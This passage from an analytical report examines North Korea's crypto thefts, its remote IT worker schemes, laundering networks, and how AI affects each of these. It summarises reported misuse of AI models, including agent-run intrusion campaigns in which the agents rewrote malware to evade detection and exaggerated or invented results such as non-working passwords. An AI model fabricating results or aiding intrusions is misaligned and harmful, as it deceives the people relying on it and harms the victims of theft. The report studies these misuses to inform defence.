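With ten flaws and equally good tools, the attacker's chance of finding at least one flaw the defender missed is 94% when each side finds half the flaws, 61% when each finds 90%, and under 10% when each finds 99%. Two searches with the same model would also tend to find the same flaws, which would lower these figures. The attacker's chance is highest when each side finds about half the flaws, and the detection rates of 2026 are close to that. Better tools reduce the attacker's chance beyond that point only if the defender searches first and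 fixes everything found. If nobody fixes anything, d is zero and better tools help only the attacker.

Only 153 of the 541 contracts in the collection by Huang and colleagues had a design that lets the owner replace the code. When Xiao and colleagues tried to warn the developers of the two contracts with new flaws, one didn't reply and they found no way to contact the other. In *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier repeated an old objection to smart contracts in general, that "a human process is actually a security feature." Bangladesh Bank got back $20 million of its money because of such a process at a bank in Sri Lanka.

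Delay hurts defenders even where a repair is possible. Gervais and Zhou simulated a defender who uses A1 against past attackers who lack it. The defender succeeded 86% to 89% of the time when detection was immediate, but only 6% to 21% of the time when it came a week later. In ordinary software, publishing a patch also shows attackers what was wrong. The models in ExploitBench received this information, so every day a company waits to install a patch now carries more risk. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders instead of releasing it generally, but that head start helps only those who install the repairs before attackers get similar models.

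Making contracts replaceable would let developers fix flaws, but someone would need the power to replace them, and hackers can steal or misuse that power. At Drift, hackers misused a similar power over the platform's settings. A contract that its owner can repair may be safer against North Korea only if stealing control over repairs is harder than finding flaws in the contract.

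## Skilled labour and the speed of operations

Hackers can get into a network by deceiving an employee or exploiting a flaw in a program, but they need skill to get from there to the systems that control the money. North Korea has thousands of people with some training in computing, but nobody outside the country can say how many of them could rob an exchange. AI might let each of them do more, or let less skilled people do the same work. The clearest evidence that it already does comes from another source of income, the remote jobs that North Koreans hold under false names.

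### How many hackers there are

South Korea's Cyber Operations Command put the number of North Korean hackers at about 8,400 in October 2024, according to two lawmakers cited in The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea* (2024). Motherboard's *South Korea now says the North has 6000 elite hackers* collected older estimates, most from around the time of the 2014 attack on Sony. One came from a defector who relied on an unverified government document. Packet Storm's *US Army report says many North Korean hackers operate from abroad* gives an American estimate, and *Number of N. Korean hackers rises to 7,700* (Kim, 2017) gives one from a research institute in Seoul.

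| Who made the estimate | Date | Number | People included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Heung-kwang, a defector, in Motherboard | Document from 2009 | 3,000 | The cyberwarfare program |
| South Korea's defense minister, in Motherboard | 2013 | 3,000 | "Elite" hackers |
| Jang Se-yul, a defector, in Motherboard | 2014 | 1,800 | Bureau 121, a unit of the Reconnaissance General Bureau |
| South Korea, in Motherboard | After the Sony attack | 6,000 | "Elite" hackers |
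| US Army, in Packet Storm | 2010 and later | At least 1,000, then more than 6,000 | Bureau 121 |
| Korea Institute for National Unification, in Kim | 2017 | 7,700 | Professional hackers, with 1,700 in seven hacking organizations |
| Cyber Operations Command, in The Korea Times | 2024 | 8,400 | State-sponsored hackers |

These numbers count different groups of people, so they don't establish steady growth. South Korea's official figure doubled in about two years, which is too fast for North Korea, which trains its hackers from school age, so officials probably changed whom they counted or learned of people they had missed. The 2017 estimate is the most informative because it separates out members of hacking organizations, who made up less than a quarter of the total. If the 8,400 breaks down in a similar way, about 1,900 people do the hacking, and many of them spy instead of stealing. The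 American and South Korean figures may also share sources, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The member states of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team think more people are working on North Korea's cyber operations than ever before, though the team gives no total for the hackers. The member states also believe the 110 Research Institute, which includes TraderTraitor, probably has the largest share of the Reconnaissance General Bureau's hackers.

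The supply of skilled hackers grows slowly. North Korea lets very few people use the internet and trains future hackers at elite high schools, according to NK Insider's *South Korea needs to take action to deal with Pyongyang’s hackers*. Moranbong University sends the Bureau talented graduates, often from well-connected families. A state that selects its hackers as teenagers can't double the number of experts within a year or two, however much money it steals.

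### Remote jobs under false names

North Korea also earns money from programmers who work for foreign companies. UN sanctions forbid this, so the programmers apply with invented or stolen identities. Accomplices in the United States keep the employers' laptops in their homes, which investigators call laptop farms, and the programmers log in from abroad so that they appear to be working there.

In September 2026, US agents raided more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. The Justice Department (2026) announced the operation in October, along with charges against 14 people, two arrests and the seizure of about 187 devices. Prosecutors accuse the two arrested Americans of helping a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies in 17 states (Greig, 2026, *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*). That averages about $43,000 per company,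 a few months' pay for an American programmer, so most of the jobs were probably short or part-time.

Estimates of the whole scheme vary widely. The monitoring team thinks the scheme earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. The team estimates that 1,000 to 2,000 such workers were abroad in early 2025, most of them in China, and another 450 to 1,200 were inside North Korea. The UN Panel of Experts had estimated 3,000 to 10,000 abroad in 2023. Some of the difference may reflect a real decline, because many workers went home during and after the pandemic and North Korea has been expanding its capacity to house them there. The number abroad may rise again, since Russian companies had contracts in early 2025 for more than 40,000 North Korean laborers, including at least several hundred programmers.

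The monitoring team's figures for income and headcount are barely consistent. The team estimates that workers abroad earn an average of $10,000 a month and that those in North Korea may earn about the same. At that rate, 1,450 to 3,200 workers would earn $174 million to $384 million a year, which overlaps only with the bottom of the income estimate. Earning $800 million would take about 6,700 workers. The team calls its headcount conservative, so it has probably missed some workers.

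The average wage seems about right. One group in Laos probably earned over $1.2 million in the 16 months to June 2024. The team names seven people linked to it, so each would have earned nearly $11,000 a month, or less if the group had more members.

Workers keep little of this money. Half usually goes to the organization that sent them, and after further cuts for the government, superiors and partners, a worker may be left with as little as 5%. Their managers must collect at least $10,000 a month from each worker, and some set targets of up to $100,000 for the best earners. Some workers hold several jobs at once. One man in Laos worked for at least three American companies in June 2024.

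Some of these workers also steal from their employers. In March 2024 a North Korean developer took $62.5 million from the blockchain game Munchables, but the thieves returned it the next day. They had apparently not prepared to launder it and had cashed out only $6,220. Two other thefts by such workers that year, from OnyxDAO and Exclusible Penthouse, brought in less than $5 million combined. Since October 2024, workers who have lost their jobs have also threatened more often to publish their former employers' data.

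These sums are small next to the wages, but the access these jobs give could be worth far more. The hackers who robbed Binance needed a long deception to get onto one engineer's computer, whereas a North Korean hired as an engineer at an exchange has a company computer from the first day. However, no such worker appears in the public accounts of the Binance and Bybit thefts.

### How AI changed the remote jobs

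In the August 2025 edition of *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers, including some who could not code or write professional English, had used its Claude models to invent careers, pass companies' coding tests and then do the work they were hired to do. Anthropic concluded that North Korea's capacity to train people had been "a major bottleneck" and that AI had eliminated it.

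The first half of that conclusion is plausible, since the workers used to train for years. The second half goes further than the evidence supports, because Anthropic can see what people ask its models, but not how many trained workers manage with little help or how many untrained ones lose their jobs within weeks. The scheme's income also fell slightly in 2024, when chatbots were already widely available. The models have improved greatly since then, and nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for 2025 or 2026.

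Vijay Balasubramaniyan, chief executive of Pindrop, which sells software for detecting fake voices and faces, told Sabin that North Koreans submitted 1 in 343 of the job applications Pindrop's customers received in 2025 and 1 in 47 in 2026. He attributes this sevenfold rise largely to cheap AI tools. Pindrop profits from alarm about such applicants, and its customers may be unusual, because a company that has just caught a North Korean applicant has a good reason to buy detection software. Better detection would also raise the number.

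Even if Pindrop's figures are accurate, they count applications, not hires, and AI has made applications much easier to write. If each worker now sends seven times as many, the share could rise this much with no increase in the number of North Korean workers, and hires might rise far less. AI would still have made a difference, because a worker who loses a job could find the next one sooner.

According to the monitoring team, the hacking units CryptoCore and TraderTraitor have also obtained ChatGPT accounts, and TraderTraitor acquired accounts for the Chinese model DeepSeek in 2025. The group blamed for the Binance theft, TraderTraitor, therefore had access to capable models more than a year before the theft. The team does not report what TraderTraitor used them for.

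### How fast the Binance money left

TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) found that the thieves took money on ten blockchains. The first withdrawals came at 20:05 UTC on October 29. In the next four minutes, the thieves emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026), which relies on Binance's own account of the attack. At 20:24, a single transaction moved about $2.5 billion, according to Donnelly's *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (2026).

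Most of the money had left within about 20 minutes. Sabin attributes that figure to Chainalysis, but the firm's published analysis gives a similar time for the exchange of $325 million in stablecoins for ether, not for the withdrawals. Donnelly's timeline does support the figure for the withdrawals. The theft continued after Binance suspended withdrawals because the thieves had already obtained permissions that worked outside the normal withdrawal system. The last unauthorized transfer came at 23:56, almost four hours after the first.

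TRM counted about 36 hours of preparation visible on the blockchains, during which the thieves rehearsed with small sums in their own wallets. They had already been inside Binance for weeks, in an operation that began in June.

Eric Jardine, the head of research at Chainalysis, told Sabin that the transfers came too fast and on too large a scale for a person to have approved each one. "It had to have been done by a computer," Jardine said. The firm's researchers also thought the speed with which the thieves laundered money and destroyed evidence suggested automation.

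None of this requires AI. A short program written in advance can send payments much faster than a person, and another can delete files afterwards. Part of the speed came from Binance, whose hot wallets pay out automatically. About 40% of the money left in one transaction, so the amount stolen per minute is a poor measure of how much work the thieves or their software did.

The rehearsals suggest that the thieves wanted a program whose every action they could predict. A language model that made its own decisions during the theft would have added risk with little benefit. AI may well have helped write and test the program beforehand, but skilled programmers could have done that without it. Better evidence of AI use would be records from a company whose model the thieves used, or recovered code with clear signs of AI authorship. The thieves destroyed their tools, which makes such code less likely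 to be found.

Speed did help them keep the money. The first freezes came at 21:14, about 70 minutes after the first withdrawal, and by then the thieves had already made the exchange for ether. But an AI system that halved the 20 minutes would not have noticeably shortened an operation that took more than four months. AI would matter much more if it shortened the weeks the thieves spent inside the network.

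### Intrusions run largely by AI agents

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first known case in which agents did most of the work of a large intrusion campaign. Anthropic discovered the campaign in September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

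Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it. They also approved the use of some stolen passwords and the final selection of data to take. In one example, a person needed 2 to 10 minutes to review what the AI agents had done in 1 to 4 hours.

The Claude agents often exaggerated their results and sometimes invented them. They reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

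Outside experts, including the security specialist Dan Tentler, doubted the 80% to 90% figure, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign, but cybersecurity critics*. It is hard to check because Anthropic derived it from the volume, pace and pattern of requests, and did not name victims or publish technical traces for other companies to look for. It is also unclear what the percentage measures. An agent that tries a thousand passwords produces a lot of activity, but a hacker could do the same in minutes with an ordinary tool. Anthropic also sells the model it was describing, though a report that hackers misused it is not ideal advertising.

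If the estimate is right and describes labour, Amdahl's law implies that the same staff could run at most five to ten times as many intrusions. Successes would increase by less, since most of the 30 attempts failed, but nobody knows how many would have succeeded without AI.

The cases from 2026 are harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking operator used AI agents to spy on more than 20 organizations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The agents handled much of the work, from writing phishing emails to sorting stolen data, and revised the operator's malware when security products detected it. The operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Anthropic published technical traces this time, and Microsoft had described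 one of the operator's methods in July, which supports at least part of the account.

Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless it is paid. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the suspected affiliate collected login tokens, which let software into an account without a password, for more than 40 organizations. AI agents did nearly all of that work. In another case, one stolen token led to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At Binance, the theft came nine days after the hackers reached two wallet engineers' computers.

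Even with AI, one of these criminals left parts of the attack infrastructure exposed, including passwords written into the software. People also still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. But Anthropic thinks that campaigns on this scale would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. None of these intrusions used its most capable models. One attacker used AI access stolen from a victim, and so paid nothing for AI during about three weeks of attacks. North Korean hackers could also steal access, so refusing them accounts would be only a partial defense.

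Data theft is easier to hand over to agents than theft from an exchange. A spy or extortionist who attacks dozens of companies can accept many failures. Hackers who have spent months getting into one exchange risk losing that work if an agent sets off an alarm, and an agent that invents results could lead them to act too early. They therefore have good reason to keep a skilled person in charge, at least until agents make fewer mistakes.

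### Wages, numbers and skill

Savings on wages are probably the least important of AI's effects on theft, even counting what hackers could earn in remote jobs instead. If AI freed 500 hackers for such jobs at $10,000 a month each, they would earn about $60 million a year, less than 1% of the Binance theft. At the same pay, all 8,400 people would earn about $1 billion a year, more than the highest estimate for the existing scheme, but North Korea would struggle to find employers for them.

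The evidence that AI allows more operations at once is much stronger. In both the Chinese and the Russian cases, a few minutes of occasional human attention kept agents working on many targets. How much this would help North Korea depends on the kind of operation. In 2024, CryptoCore wrote to more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies, and the monitoring team credits it with stealing at least $33.5 million between January 2024 and May 2025. FaceStealer, another broad campaign, took more than $400 million in a similar length of time. Doubling a campaign as successful as FaceStealer could bring in about $270 million more a year, but doubling one like CryptoCore's would add little.

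AI has lowered the skill required for remote jobs and, judging by the ShinyHunters cases, for large-scale data theft. North Korea's income would increase most if AI also lowered the skill required to operate inside an exchange's network. TraderTraitor took about 40 times as much from Bybit alone as CryptoCore took in those 17 months. The monitoring team describes the two groups as closely related, with similar operations, but considers CryptoCore less sophisticated. If AI closed that gap, North Korea would have a second team capable of record thefts without years of training.

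No published case shows that this has happened. For now, AI probably affects North Korea's labour mainly by letting skilled people run more operations at once and less skilled people hold jobs they could not have held before.

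## Laundering and cashing out

North Korea can't spend the cryptocurrency its hackers steal from exchanges until someone converts it into something sellers will accept. Software now does much of the moving and hiding of the stolen funds. Converting them still depends on brokers with cash and connections, and there is little sign that AI has changed this.

### From stolen coins to spendable money

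The thieves usually begin by exchanging any tokens an issuer could freeze for bitcoin or ether. To hide where the coins came from, they spread them over many addresses, move them between blockchains and mix them with other people's coins. A broker then buys the coins for ordinary currency, which the state uses to pay for goods. The order of these steps varies. North Korea can skip the sale to a broker when the other side of a deal accepts stablecoins, as in some of its fuel and arms deals.

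The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes three points at which outsiders can still freeze the money: when the thieves convert it to bitcoin, when they convert it to a stablecoin, and when they cash out at an exchange. Each chance is brief, so companies and authorities in several countries have to act together.

People call money "laundered" at any of these stages, which can make early figures sound worse than they are. According to *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Bybit thieves laundered at least $160 million within 48 hours. That probably means they had started hiding the money, not that North Korea had the cash.

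### Where the Bybit and Binance money went

Most of the public figures on the money stolen from Binance come from the tracing firm Elliptic. Radar Digital's *Binance* (2026) reports Elliptic's count for November 2, EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reports Elliptic's count for November 7, and Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reports a later one. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* covers the first day.

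*Among the 2 Trillion Won Cryptocurrency Taken by North Korea*, from The Asia Business Daily, gives early figures for the Bybit theft, some of them from the exchange's chief executive. Later figures come from a statement by the non-profit Security Alliance (SEAL) (2025) and a Bybit press release (2026). Owen and També cite the monitoring team's finding that brokers had cashed out everything by September 2025.

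| Theft and date | Stolen | Frozen | Unmoved or still traceable | Converted or mixed | Probably cashed out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, February 23, 2025 | $1.5 billion | – | – | At least $160 million | – | CSIS |
| Bybit, March 4, 2025 | $1.4 billion | – | 77% | About $900 million turned into bitcoin | – | The Asia Business Daily |
| Bybit, June 2025 | $1.5 billion | – | – | More than $1 billion | A significant part | Security Alliance |
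| Bybit, September 2025 | Almost $1.5 billion | – | – | – | All | Owen and També |
| Bybit, August 2026 | $1.5 billion | $30.5 million, besides $48.4 million recovered | – | – | – | Bybit |
| Binance, October 30, 2026 | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion | – | – | TRM Labs |
| Binance, November 2, 2026 | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | $3.24 billion | $2.2 million mixed | An insignificant part | Radar Digital |
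| Binance, November 7, 2026 | – | – | The stolen bitcoin and the main ether holdings | About $175 million turned into bitcoin | – | EconoTimes |
| Binance, about November 20, 2026 | – | $2.85 billion | $2.35 billion | $149 million mixed | – | Radar Digital |

The Binance thieves converted money to bitcoin more slowly than the Bybit thieves, even though they stole four times as much. They converted about $175 million in nine days, while the Bybit thieves converted about $900 million in 11. The comparison is rough, because part of the Binance haul was already bitcoin and the Binance thieves also had other coins to exchange for ether. But they left most of what they had secured untouched for at least a week.

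The thieves sped up their laundering in the second half of November. CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026) reports that about 90% of the mixing up to November 20 took place in the last four days, while the thieves also moved 488,000 ether. The mixing averaged about $34 million a day over those four days. Nobody outside the operation knows why they waited. They may have wanted attention to fade, or needed time to agree terms with brokers.

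The value of the linked wallets fell from $3.24 billion to $2.35 billion because some of the coins had left them and the rest had lost value, so the drop doesn't mean that North Korea had cashed out $900 million. On November 7, about 2,300 bitcoin were worth $175 million. Two weeks later, 2,310 bitcoin were worth $149 million, which implies that the price fell by about 15%. A fall of that size would cut the value of the 18,270 bitcoin that TRM found the thieves holding the day after the theft by about $210 million.

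Greig reported on November 2 that Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy assistant director in the FBI's Cyber Division, thought about half the stolen money had moved so many times that recovering more would be incredibly difficult. But Elliptic could still identify wallets holding half of the stolen money that day. The larger obstacle was that no issuer could freeze most of it.

### Why issuers froze so much more after Binance

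Companies froze roughly 3% of the Bybit money and 44% of the Binance money. Most of the difference comes from what the thieves took. Bybit lost ether, which nobody could have cancelled even with an instant alert. Binance lost billions of dollars in stablecoins, which their issuers can freeze. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing TRM, reports that Tether froze 971 million USDT 37 minutes after the main withdrawal and that Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later. Together, these two freezes make up more than 60% of all the Binance money frozen by November 2.

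Speed mattered as well. Chainalysis found that the thieves quickly gathered $500 million in stablecoins to exchange for ether. They exchanged $325 million in nearly 20 minutes, about $16 million a minute, then sent the remaining $175 million to other wallets, probably to avoid the freezes. Another hour at that pace would have put almost $1 billion more beyond the reach of a freeze, although the thieves were already getting a poor price, which would probably have worsened.

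The US Secret Service told the industry that it worked with companies and the Justice Department within minutes of the attack to find and freeze the money, according to Greig. But after the Bybit theft, the thieves laundered more than $1 billion in about four months even though defenders shared a free list of their addresses, offered rewards for freezing funds and traced the coins around the clock, according to the Security Alliance. So the type of coin probably explains more of the difference in the share frozen than better preparation does. If the next large victim holds mostly bitcoin and ether, that share could fall back toward Bybit's.

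### Frozen money and returned money

A freeze stops coins from moving but doesn't return them to their owner. Usually a court must let the authorities seize the coins and then decide who should have them. On November 12 the Justice Department said it had approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion from the Binance theft. Stone (2026) points out in *Binance Hack Money* that this was part of the $2.7 billion already frozen. By November 16, nobody had received any of the money and the department had not announced a date for returning it.

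Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* describes the whole $1.2 billion as seized, though restraining coins can mean only locking them where they are. Binance announced the same day that it had replaced all the stolen assets, so its customers don't depend on the recovery. Any money the courts release will presumably go to the company.

Reports disagree about how much money has been recovered. *바이낸스 해킹 연계 지갑, 나흘간 이더 약 48만 개 이동…일부는 비트코인으로 교환* (채, 2026) reports that $32 million had been recovered and $2.8 billion frozen by November 21. Yet *Binance hack recovery* (The Korea Daily, 2026) reports that Binance had got back $28 million by December 2, with help from the stablecoin issuer BitGo, and calls this the first major recovery. The two figures may overlap, or the earlier one may include money that had not yet reached Binance.

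Even if they are separate, they total only $60 million, less than 1% of the theft. Bybit has recovered about 3% of its loss, a larger share than Binance, though Bybit has had almost a year and a half to do it. The delay makes little difference to North Korea, because it can't spend frozen coins whether or not Binance gets them back.

### Automation and the evidence on AI

By November 2, Elliptic had counted about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions on 11 blockchains from less than four days of laundering. The launderers moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds on average. The Security Alliance counted 11,633 wallets in the roughly four months of laundering after the Bybit theft. If the two counts are comparable, the Binance launderers opened wallets about 30 times as fast.

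This pace led some observers to suspect AI agents. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of Elliptic, examined the transactions and concluded that programs had clearly made them, but that "nothing we have seen demonstrates an AI agent making decisions," according to the report quoted by Radar Digital. The transfers came at regular intervals and in amounts that appeared preset. When an operation failed, the software repeated it, as an ordinary program would. An agent able to judge the situation would probably have tried something else at least some of the time.

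Greig reports that Robinson thought people were probably overseeing the programs. Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, similarly described software that starts the next stage of laundering as soon as a wallet receives money, which can be done without AI.

The number of transactions is weaker evidence of automation than these patterns. At their peak, the launderers made 1,300 transactions an hour on one blockchain. About 22 people sending one transfer a minute could have matched that rate, but they are unlikely to have kept to fixed intervals for days. This kind of automation also predates useful language models. US charges from 2020, which Owen and També summarize, describe hundreds of automated transactions used to launder coins stolen from an exchange in 2018.

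Elliptic's analysis is evidence against the idea that agents chose each transfer as events unfolded, which the speed had seemed to suggest. It doesn't rule out other uses of AI. The launderers could have had a model write the programs, plan the operation or find faults during rehearsals, and the transfers would look just as regular. An agent could also have started an ordinary program and let it run.

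Launderers may also be using AI to argue with cryptocurrency companies. A representative of one such company told Owen and També that launderers linked to North Korea used to give up when the company held one of their transfers and refused a refund. Now they may send 50 to 70 messages about it. Their English messages have correct grammar and complicated sentences, which might mean that software writes them. This is one person's impression, and a good English speaker could write the same messages. But language models could plausibly help with this work, because they can cheaply keep up dozens of tedious arguments with customer service.

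### Chinese laundering networks

North Korea hands much of this work to what TRM Labs describes as a network of Chinese brokers and underground banks. An underground bank typically takes in money in one country and pays out from its own funds in another, so no transfer has to cross the border. Michael Barnhart of DTEX told Greig that TraderTraitor passes stolen money to such networks unusually fast, even compared with other North Korean groups. Once the launderers have the money, he said, they bear the whole risk of it being frozen.

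The Security Alliance similarly says that the launderers pay North Korea the value of the coins, minus a fee, when they take them over, and lose money if someone freezes the coins later. North Korea therefore has its income long before the public trail ends. A late freeze can hurt the launderers without taking anything back from the state, although the launderers would presumably charge a larger fee next time.

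The handover probably hadn't happened by the time of the largest Binance freezes. For it to have happened, a broker would have had to pay for billions of dollars in coins within about an hour, even though everyone knew that issuers could cancel many of them. Elliptic told Owen and També that it suspects ownership often changes later, after the coins have passed through many addresses and been converted to bitcoin. North Korea therefore probably bore most of the loss from those early freezes. Under an agreement to share the proceeds by percentage, it would have borne much of the loss even if the handover had already happened.

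Court and sanctions records document parts of these networks. In March 2020, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals, Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, with laundering more than $100 million from an exchange hack, and the US Treasury announced sanctions against people laundering for Lazarus Group. The pair had turned nearly $1.4 million of the stolen money into Apple gift cards, according to records cited by Owen and També. Their use of gift cards suggests that good outlets for stolen coins were hard to find, at least then.

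The Cambodian company Huione Group handled much more criminal money overall. US authorities named it a primary money-laundering concern in 2025. According to DL News, they accused its payments business of helping to launder $37.6 million stolen from DMM Bitcoin and other cryptocurrency companies. Cambodia's central bank announced the liquidation of that business in December 2025.

ICIJ, an international group of investigative journalists, found that more than $408 million moved from Huione to customer accounts at Binance between July 2024 and July 2025. Binance had already agreed to pay $4.3 billion over violations of US anti-money-laundering law, and court-appointed monitors were supervising it at the time. Huione had many kinds of criminal customers, so most of that money may have been unrelated to North Korea.

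The specific brokers described in public reports handled little of the stolen money. DL News, citing the monitoring team, reports that at least $60 million was cashed out through Russian brokers and more than $100 million of Bybit money was converted with the help of a partner in Hong Kong. Even if both sums came entirely from the Bybit theft, together they would be about 11% of the amount stolen.

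No reliable public figure for the launderers' usual fee appears to exist. CryptoSlate's *North Korea’s hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion* reports an estimate by the security researcher Tay Monahan that the hackers may have laundered up to $1.5 billion of the roughly $1.8 billion in exchange thefts that Monahan attributes to North Korea. If they laundered the full $1.5 billion, the other 17% was frozen, spent on transaction fees or still waiting to be laundered. But the estimate covers how much money got through, not how much the brokers then paid for it, so the older estimate that North Korea sometimes received only a third of the coins' value could also be right.

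### Trust, cash and buyers

A program can open another thousand wallets in a few hours at almost no cost, but finding someone who will pay $100 million for coins that the FBI is looking for is much harder, because the buyer needs both the money and a way to resell the coins. Cash is also hard to handle, since a billion dollars in hundred-dollar bills weighs about ten tonnes and someone has to collect, store and guard it.

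Some launderers use escrow to avoid being cheated. Owen and També report that Elliptic saw coins from North Korean thefts enter private escrow deals on Chinese-language marketplaces, in which a middleman holds the coins until both sides have delivered. The parties can't take a dispute to court, so they depend on the middleman's reputation.

They also need people who will open accounts in their own names. Two investigators told Owen and També that these helpers usually want to stop once they learn they are working for North Korea. An expert in NK PRO's *North Korea turns to crime networks, mules to launder stolen crypto* (2026) argues that investigators must trace the money beyond the blockchain, into crime networks and cash.

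The Bybit case gives a rough idea of the networks' capacity. Brokers cashed out about $1.5 billion in seven months, or a little over $200 million a month. The Binance thieves still had about $3.6 billion in unfrozen funds on November 2. At the Bybit pace, cashing it out would take about 17 months, until the spring of 2028. The networks may have grown since 2025, and they may not have been working at full capacity then. The estimate also doesn't account for the fall in coin prices or anything North Korea spends directly in stablecoins. Still, the Binance money will probably take much longer to spend than it took to steal and scatter.

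So trust, cash and buyers probably limit laundering more than computation does, although the evidence is indirect because the public can't see the brokers' side. AI could still help in smaller ways, by writing to more potential buyers, translating between Korean and Chinese, or finding better prices on DeFi services. Better prices might save a fair amount on a haul this size, since one percentage point of $3.6 billion is $36 million. But an agent can't give a broker more cash, and a stranger with stolen coins has little reason to trust one.

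### Tracing and freezing at machine speed

Defenders have automation too. TRM sells what it calls an AI investigation platform, and Chainalysis sells AI agents for examining blockchains. There seems to be no public measurement of how much either speeds up investigations or how much stolen money it has helped freeze.

Ordinary software can usually follow coins from one wallet to the next, because the ledger records every transfer. If the launderers open a wallet every 25 seconds, a list of addresses will be missing 144 wallets after an hour. According to Greig, Elliptic warned companies that one-off checks and fixed lists would not keep up. Defenders therefore need to keep watching wallets they have already checked. AI might help more where the trail is uncertain, such as in judging whether coins leaving a mixer belong to the thieves. A mistake could freeze an innocent person's money, so companies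 have good reason to let a human decide.

Faster freezing also has limits. If the issuers had acted before the $325 million exchange began, the frozen share of the Binance money would have risen from 44% to about 49%. Even an instant response would have left the thieves with about half the money, unless other large sums in stablecoins also got away. To stop more, defenders would need help from the services that exchange and move coins that have no issuer.

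### Whether DeFi services can and should block stolen funds

After the Binance theft, the FBI asked the whole cryptocurrency industry to block transactions from the thieves' addresses. Radcliffe notes that the request included DeFi services and the operators of nodes, the computers that run a blockchain. Several platforms answered that they were decentralized and could not stop anyone from making a transaction.

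The developers of some decentralized services can't make them refuse a customer, because nobody can change the smart contracts they run on. But many services that call themselves decentralized have a company that runs the website, or a group that can pause or replace the program. The Security Alliance complains that people spend hours arguing about how decentralized a service is before anyone acts, while the thieves keep moving the money.

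The alliance also argues that services should act where they can. More than 95% of the stolen Bybit money passed through decentralized services, which earn fees on each transaction. Even a single 0.3% fee on that money would have brought in more than $4 million. Keeping that income after a warning from the FBI is hard to defend, whether or not the services had a duty to block the transactions.

Opponents of blocking reasonably worry that whoever can stop a thief's transaction can also stop an honest customer's, by mistake or under government pressure. Hackers can also steal or misuse such powers, as they did at Drift. A power only to delay large transfers for a few hours would carry less risk, but would inconvenience honest customers who need their money quickly.

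Thieves can still move stolen money when only some services block them. Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) describes how, after the KelpDAO theft, the hackers moved about $175 million into two new wallets and began hiding it while parts of the industry tried to block them. But when fewer services accept the thieves' coins, converting large sums takes longer and gets worse prices, and the Binance thieves had already lost 12% in one conversion. Authorities can also close a service that won't cooperate if they can find its operators. According to Bybit, German authorities have dismantled an exchange that allegedly laundered money stolen from Bybit. German and Swiss authorities later disrupted a mixer together.

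### Bybit's suit against North Korea

On August 8, 2026, Bybit announced that it had sued North Korea, the Reconnaissance General Bureau and Lazarus Group in a federal court in Washington. The defendants also include unidentified people and companies that hold or move the stolen coins. The court has issued a preliminary injunction that forbids them to transfer the coins Bybit has identified, and found that Bybit was likely to win.

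North Korea is unlikely to pay a judgment, so the injunction matters mainly for exchanges and other companies that hold some of the coins. The Security Alliance had complained a year earlier that many cryptocurrency services freeze stolen funds only when the police ask, and ignore civil court orders or say that the court has no authority over them. In ordinary banking, a theft victim can go straight to a civil court for a freeze. Bybit's case will show how many cryptocurrency companies will freeze funds on a civil court's order.

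Bybit's suit involves little money so far. More than 28 exchanges and custodians have frozen about $30.5 million, and if Bybit got all of it, its total recovery would rise to about 5% of the theft. Bybit could recover more through the suit if investigators find other coins that the launderers have not sold, but according to the monitoring team, none were left by September 2025, almost a year before Bybit announced the suit.

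## What tests of AI hacking ability measure

Stolen coins leave a public trail, but outsiders rarely learn how the hackers moved through the victim's network before the theft, so much of the evidence on what AI could do at that stage comes from tests. The results have improved quickly. In April 2026 the best model could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended simulated network. In November a newer model took over a much better defended one in all 12 attempts. But a model in these tests doesn't have to trick an engineer, hide from a security team or get away with the money.

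### Isolated puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a hacker looks for a weakness in a small target system and proves success by retrieving hidden text. Researchers can repeat these puzzles cheaply and see which separate skills a model has, such as analyzing an unfamiliar program or attacking a website. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses 95 of these narrow tasks at four difficulty levels, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level tasks. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

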